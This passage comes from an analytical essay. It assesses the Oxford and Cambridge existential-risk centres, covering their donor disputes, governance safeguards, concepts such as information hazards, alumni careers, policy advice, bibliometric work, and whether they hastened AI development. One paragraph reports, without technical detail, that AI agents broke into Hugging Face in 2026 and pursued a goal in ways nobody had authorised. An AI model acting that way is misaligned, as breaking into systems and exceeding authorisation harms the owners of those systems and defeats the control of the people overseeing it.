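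There is firmer evidence that a donor tried to influence how Oxford governed the institute. During the dispute over the freeze, staff asked Open Philanthropy to tell the university's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. They told Ough that this was badly received. Although the staff had requested the intervention and wanted only to hire people with money they already had, the faculty had some reason to worry about who was in charge when its largest donor bypassed it.

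### Safeguards

The rules that Bostrom's staff resented are also a university's main protection against donor influence. With outside faculty members on the appointment panels, neither Bostrom nor a donor could fill the institute with friends. Sandberg is probably right that insisting on conventional credentials kept out some good candidates, including people from under-represented groups. A panel could drop that requirement and still include outside faculty members.

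A university can do several other things to protect a centre's independence:

- It can refuse to let one donor provide more than, say, half of the centre's income, although a cap like that would have cut Berkeley's centre to a fraction of its size.
- It can publish every large gift and its conditions, so that readers can judge for themselves.
- It can put the right to publish in the grant agreement and keep the donor out of appointments.
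- It can pay for a few permanent posts itself, and reserve some of them for people who doubt the centre's main claims.

There is little evidence about how well any of these measures would work in this field. Berkeley's record supports giving professors posts that don't depend on the centre, but it is only one case, and those professors still need donors to pay their students. Publishing gifts shows that a centre depends on its donors but doesn't make it less dependent. Reserving posts for sceptics would address the selection problem most directly, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a sceptic, and donors might not want to pay for those posts.

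None of these measures would have prevented the dispute at Oxford, which was about administration. To prevent it, the faculty and the institute needed an agreement before the £13.3 million grant arrived. The agreement could have specified how many appointments the faculty would process each year, how long each should take, and how much of the grant would pay for extra administrators. An administrator on £50,000 a year would have cost £250,000 over five years, or less than 2 per cent of the grant. The agreement could also have named an independent person to settle disputes, and set a date by which the institute could leave with its staff and remaining money if the arrangement failed. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, when he would still have had most of the staff and money.

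## What the centres have produced

The Oxford and Cambridge centres set out to prevent a catastrophe, so their success would be hard to observe. If their work cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone this century from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, on average. But humanity's chance of surviving the century would have risen only from 90 to 91 per cent, so people looking back in 2100 could learn almost nothing about the centres' effect from the fact that humanity had survived.

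Results such as papers, careers and laws can be observed sooner, but it is hard to say how much of these the centres caused. In a January 2019 report, for example, Cambridge researchers called for business school rankings to take account of sustainability. Four days later the Financial Times announced a complete review of its ranking method. The report may have prompted the review, but the newspaper could easily have been planning it for months.

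Most of the record also comes from people who worked at the centres. Sandberg warns that his history of the Oxford institute is not unbiased. He also says that outside associates did "the lion's share of field building" in many of the institute's subjects.

### Ideas

In 2011 Bostrom published a classification of "information hazards", meaning true information that can do harm, such as instructions for making a virus spread more easily. Szilard had acted on the same idea in the 1930s, when he tried to keep physicists from publishing on fission, but Bostrom named it and sorted the cases into types. In 2019 four of his colleagues and one outside specialist applied it to biotechnology, where the same result can help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind made "information hazards" one of six headings in a survey of the risks of language models. They used the term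 more narrowly, mainly for private or dangerous facts that a model might reveal. This is good evidence of influence, because people outside the institute adapted the term. Sandberg says the institute's staff also helped other organisations with their policies on such information, but he does not name the organisations.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. It applies when any one of several well-meaning groups can do something that affects everybody, and none of them can be sure whether it will do good or harm. Suppose ten laboratories each have a result that would be dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If publication required six of the ten to agree, the chance would fall to about three in a million.

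Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend a "principle of conformity", under which a group treats the restraint of others in its position as some reason to hold back too. The principle can also silence someone who is right, because a scientist who alone sees a danger and wants to warn the public has the same reason to hold back as one who alone fails to see it. Sandberg would rather have institutions coordinate such decisions than rely on each group's restraint.

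Sandberg says both ideas have become "almost commonplace" in discussions of humanity's future. That is probably true, but many people in those discussions worked at the institute or grew up reading its papers. The term "existential risk" has spread further. Cambridge put it in the name of a centre, and Cremer and Kemp used it even while attacking Bostrom's definition.

Cremer told Ough that a good part of the Oxford institute's research was of low quality and "maybe even harmful" for understanding global risk. She thinks it is a mistake to sort risks into separate categories such as AI and pandemics, because the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. Seth Baum, who runs an independent institute for the study of catastrophic risk, was less critical. He thought the paperclip machine was out of date, since AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one that takes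 over the world, though he accepted that this might change. He also credited the institute with backing up its fame with serious research, unlike some celebrities who write about the end of civilisation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 partly support both Bostrom's view and Baum's. They pursued a goal in ways nobody had authorised, as Bostrom would have expected, but they did so as a large group, which is closer to what Baum described.

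Researchers at the institute also disagreed with one another. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer there, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of separate services, without building any single machine that pursues its own goals. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much of what happened with language models.

### People

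Ough reports that dozens of people who once worked at the Oxford institute are now at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Some of them have had a good deal of influence:

- Paul Christiano spent a period at the institute and later worked at OpenAI. He then founded the research centre from which the evaluator METR developed, and in 2024 the American government's AI Safety Institute made him its head of AI safety.
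- Jan Leike worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic.
- Jade Leung, an early member of the governance programme, went to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.
- Jason Matheny started forecasting tournaments at an American intelligence research agency, which he later directed. He became head of RAND in 2022.
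- Owain Evans, with two of the institute's research scholars, produced a test of whether language models tell the truth. According to Ough, major developers still use it.
- Katja Grace, with Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI.

Outsiders can check these careers, which makes them better evidence than the institute's opinion of its own ideas. They show that the institute chose people well, but not that it made much difference to their careers. Someone who applied to an institute for the future of humanity in 2015 already cared about the subject and might have reached the same job without it. The institute probably mattered most in its early years, when few other places would pay such a person. By 2018, when it started its scheme for young researchers, Berkeley and several companies were hiring too.

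We also can't tell much from these careers about whether these people have made AI safer. An evaluator can discover a dangerous ability in a model before its release, and a safety team can change how the company trains it. But a company can also overrule its safety team, which is roughly what Leike said happened to him.

### Conferences and advice to governments

The Cambridge centre helped to organise the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Bostrom, Price, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind took part. Leading AI researchers from around the world signed an open letter that came out of the conference and called for research on making AI safe and beneficial to society. Musk then gave $10 million for such research, which Ough calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The Oxford institute's $1.8 million in 2015 came from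 this round of grants.

The conference probably changed more than most academic meetings do, since the letter and the grants followed within months. It helped that the letter called only for more research and not for a slowdown, so the head of an AI company could sign it without giving anything up. When the same institute called for a pause in 2023, no leading company complied.

Three years after Puerto Rico, 26 researchers from both universities, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop the Oxford institute had organised. They wrote about people who use AI to do harm, for instance by automating fraudulent emails or spreading propaganda, rather than about machines that escape control. They advised researchers to consider possible misuse before publishing and to learn from computer security, where people who find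 a flaw often delay announcing it until someone has fixed it.

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The report's first author had by then moved from Oxford to OpenAI, where several of his co-authors already worked, so the report's advice very likely influenced the decision. A university workshop can rarely be linked so clearly to a company's decision. But OpenAI released the full model that November, and the companies have since kept many of their models closed for commercial reasons as well. Both centres claim credit for the report, so it should be counted only once in any total of their achievements.

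The claims about influence on governments are harder to assess. Sandberg names eight people from the Oxford institute who presented to the British Parliament, and says that Allan Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Parliaments hear many witnesses, and an invitation shows that politicians were interested but not that they acted on what they heard. Accounts of such events can also become exaggerated. Sandberg writes that Bostrom was invited to address the 70th General Assembly of the United Nations in 2015, whereas Ough, who admires Bostrom, says that he briefed a United Nations committee.

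Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in 2021. This is independent evidence that the book had reached a head of government. But the speech was about climate change, so it is little evidence of the influence of Ord's views on AI.

In Britain, the Cambridge centre helped to set up an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. Such groups are informal and open to any member of either house, but they have no power to make law. They are useful because they give researchers regular access to politicians from several parties, some of whom will later be ministers. Researchers from both universities also worked on *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and Sandberg says a minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. To show that the report had any effect, one would have to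 compare its recommendations with what the government did next and ask officials where their ideas came from.

The best-documented advice was on biology. In 2017 a group that included Cambridge researchers asked 30 European and American experts which developments in biological engineering deserved attention, and published a list of 20. The group used a method called horizon scanning, in which each expert proposes issues and scores everyone's proposals privately. The experts then discuss the proposals and score them again, so that one confident speaker can't decide the result. The researchers presented the list that year to the countries in the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2018 to scientific advisers of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

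These were the right audiences, and unlike most advice about superintelligence, the list can now be tested. Someone could count how many of the 20 issues became important, then do the same for a list that a few biologists wrote in an afternoon.

### Papers

Bostrom complained in 2013 that Scopus, a large research database, contained 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on "human extinction". That comparison depends on searching for one phrase. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues built a much fuller bibliography at the Cambridge centre, partly with the centre's Templeton grant, and described it in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*. They searched Scopus for more than 25 phrases, including "existential risk", "doomsday" and "end of civilization", and by August 2018 had found 12,635 publications.

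Fifty-one volunteers read the titles and abstracts of 10,001 publications between them. They had to count a publication as relevant only if it was explicitly about a risk that could kill roughly ten million people or more, end civilisation or wipe out the human species. In total, 2,313 publications, or 23 per cent, were judged relevant by at least one volunteer.

The readers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. Two or more readers assessed 5,961 of them. At least one reader judged 1,722 of these relevant, but two or more did so for only 628. They agreed most about biotechnology and much less about war or the collapse of ecosystems. People who study the field don't agree on how strictly to define it, so it may contain about 600 papers or more than 2,000.

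Shackelford and colleagues then trained a neural network to guess from the first 200 words of an abstract whether each remaining paper was relevant. They trained it on 80 per cent of the papers that people had already labelled and tested it on the rest. The network has three settings, because missing fewer relevant papers means flagging more irrelevant ones. The table shows how each setting did in the test and how many of 2,758 unread papers it flagged.

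| Setting | Relevant papers it finds | Flagged papers that are relevant | Papers flagged out of 2,758 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Middle | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Strict | 50% | 50% | 243 |

CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* is a useful tool for anyone reviewing the subject, with monthly updates from June 2019 onwards. With its cautious setting, a reader would skip more than half of the papers and miss only about one relevant paper in 25.

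The bibliography is much weaker as evidence of the centres' influence. It counts papers on existential risk regardless of who wrote them, and does not record whether the writers had heard of either centre. Shackelford and colleagues say that the number of publications is growing exponentially, but they fitted a quadratic curve, which means steadier growth. They also found that relevant papers were a shrinking share of the total, and noticed an apparent surge in publications after 2000 and a sharp fall after 2010. They did not explain the fall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Cambridge centre, announced in 2012, set off a boom. The bibliography also leaves out many books, including Rees's *Our Final Century*, and books have probably been the field's most influential work.

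A study of the centres' influence would have to follow citations. It could take the papers that first used a term such as "information hazard", exclude citations by anyone who had worked at the centres or written with their staff, and count the rest by discipline. Many citations from virologists or lawyers would be stronger evidence of influence than many from other researchers of existential risk.

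Sandberg says that a study of measures against Covid, led by Jan Brauner, became one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of the journal *Science*. This can hardly be true of academic citations, because the journal's leading papers have tens of thousands. It is more plausible for mentions in the news and on social media. The paper estimated how well measures such as closing schools had worked, and it was useful to governments at the time. It came out of an institute that studied catastrophes, but it is not evidence of the quality of the work on superintelligence.

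### Whether the centres hastened what they feared

The most serious criticism is that the centres made superintelligence more likely or brought it closer. They told ambitious people that a machine could soon become the most powerful thing on earth, introduced them to each other, and trained staff for the companies those people founded. Bostrom meant *Superintelligence* as a warning, but some of them may have seen an opportunity in it, which would make the book itself an information hazard.

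OpenAI is the best example. Early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote that Bostrom's book, which Musk had also praised, was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. That May, in an email to Musk that became public years later in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and thought it would be better if somebody other than Google built it first. In December they founded OpenAI with others, including Ilya Sutskever, who, like Musk, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. So fear of the technology was one of the reasons for founding a company that did a great deal to speed it up. Altman didn't mention Bostrom's book in the email, but the timing makes it likely that the book contributed.

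This also resembles the unilateralist's curse. If several groups each wonder whether they could build a dangerous machine more responsibly than the others, the most confident group will go ahead, and it may be the one that most overestimates its abilities. Its rivals then have a reason to follow.

Another link is Tallinn, who helped found the Cambridge centre and was an early investor in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, where he led a $124 million funding round in 2021. An investor who worries about safety can argue that the company would have found the money anyway, and that it is better to have an investor who will ask awkward questions. This argument is reasonable if the company was turning investors away, but weak if it was struggling to raise money, because then the investment helped it to exist.

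The technical work raises the same problem. Ough credits Leike and Christiano with helping to create, after their time at the institute, the method of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. They wanted machines to learn what people want. The method also made chatbots pleasant enough for millions of people to use, and the success of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, so this safety research led fairly directly to faster development. However, companies also use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Leike and Christiano were working for DeepMind and OpenAI by the time they published the method, so Oxford is only partly responsible for its good and bad effects.

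The case against the centres is much weaker for DeepMind. Demis Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's conference in January 2011, but he had co-founded the company the year before. Google bought it in January 2014, several months before *Superintelligence* came out. Shane Legg, a co-founder, was already interested in superintelligence, and the company met its first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference linked to the Singularity Institute, which was not part of any university.

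Defenders of the centres can also argue that the companies would have arisen anyway. In 2012 a neural network beat all its rivals at recognising objects in photographs, and large technology firms began to hire people who could build such programs. The firms wanted better search engines, advertisements and translations because these would be profitable, regardless of what philosophers wrote. Meta built large language models under a chief scientist, Yann LeCun, who thought fears of extinction were absurd. Chinese companies with no known ties to Oxford or Cambridge have also built such models.

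This reply is convincing about whether somebody would have built powerful AI, but less so about when. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google, which had similar technology, had been slower to offer it to the public. Without OpenAI, the rush might have come a year or two later. Ough thinks the world would also have invented AI governance without the Oxford institute, but later and with fewer trained people. Anyone who accepts that the institute brought the precautions forward cannot consistently rule out that it brought the danger forward too.

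Whether the centres did good depends on whether they brought forward a reliable way to control superintelligence by more years than they brought forward superintelligence itself. Suppose that without them superintelligence would have arrived in 2045 and the way to control it in 2050, leaving five dangerous years. If the centres brought superintelligence forward by three years and control by six, the gap shrinks to two years, and they did good even though they hastened AI. If they brought control forward by only one year, the gap grows to seven. Nobody knows the real dates, but the example shows that evidence that the centres hastened AI, or that they produced useful safety research, isn't enough by itself to judge them.

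Bostrom told Ough that it was "too early to tell" whether his institute had done good or harm. Some of the evidence already exists, though, and people could collect more of it:

- **Founders' and investors' papers from before each company began.** Pitches and emails would show whether they mentioned the centres' arguments, and whether other investors were waiting. The lawsuit over OpenAI has released some of these.
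- **Investment before and after 2014.** The progress of 2012 should have helped all AI companies. If money for those that aimed at general intelligence grew much faster after Bostrom's book than money for the others, the book becomes a more likely cause.
- **What former staff did at the companies.** A list of those who worked on making models more capable, and those who worked on testing or restraining them, would show which the centres had mostly supplied. It would also help to know how long similar vacancies stayed open, since a company that can replace someone within a month loses little if that person never applies.
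- **How quickly unconnected companies caught up.** If firms with no ties to the centres reached the same abilities within a few months by their own methods, the centres can't have brought the technology forward by much. If they mostly copied OpenAI, the centres' part in its founding matters more.

The companies hold most of these records and have little reason to publish them. The centres could at least publish a full list of former staff and visitors, with the jobs they went on to, and disclose any investments their founders made in AI companies.
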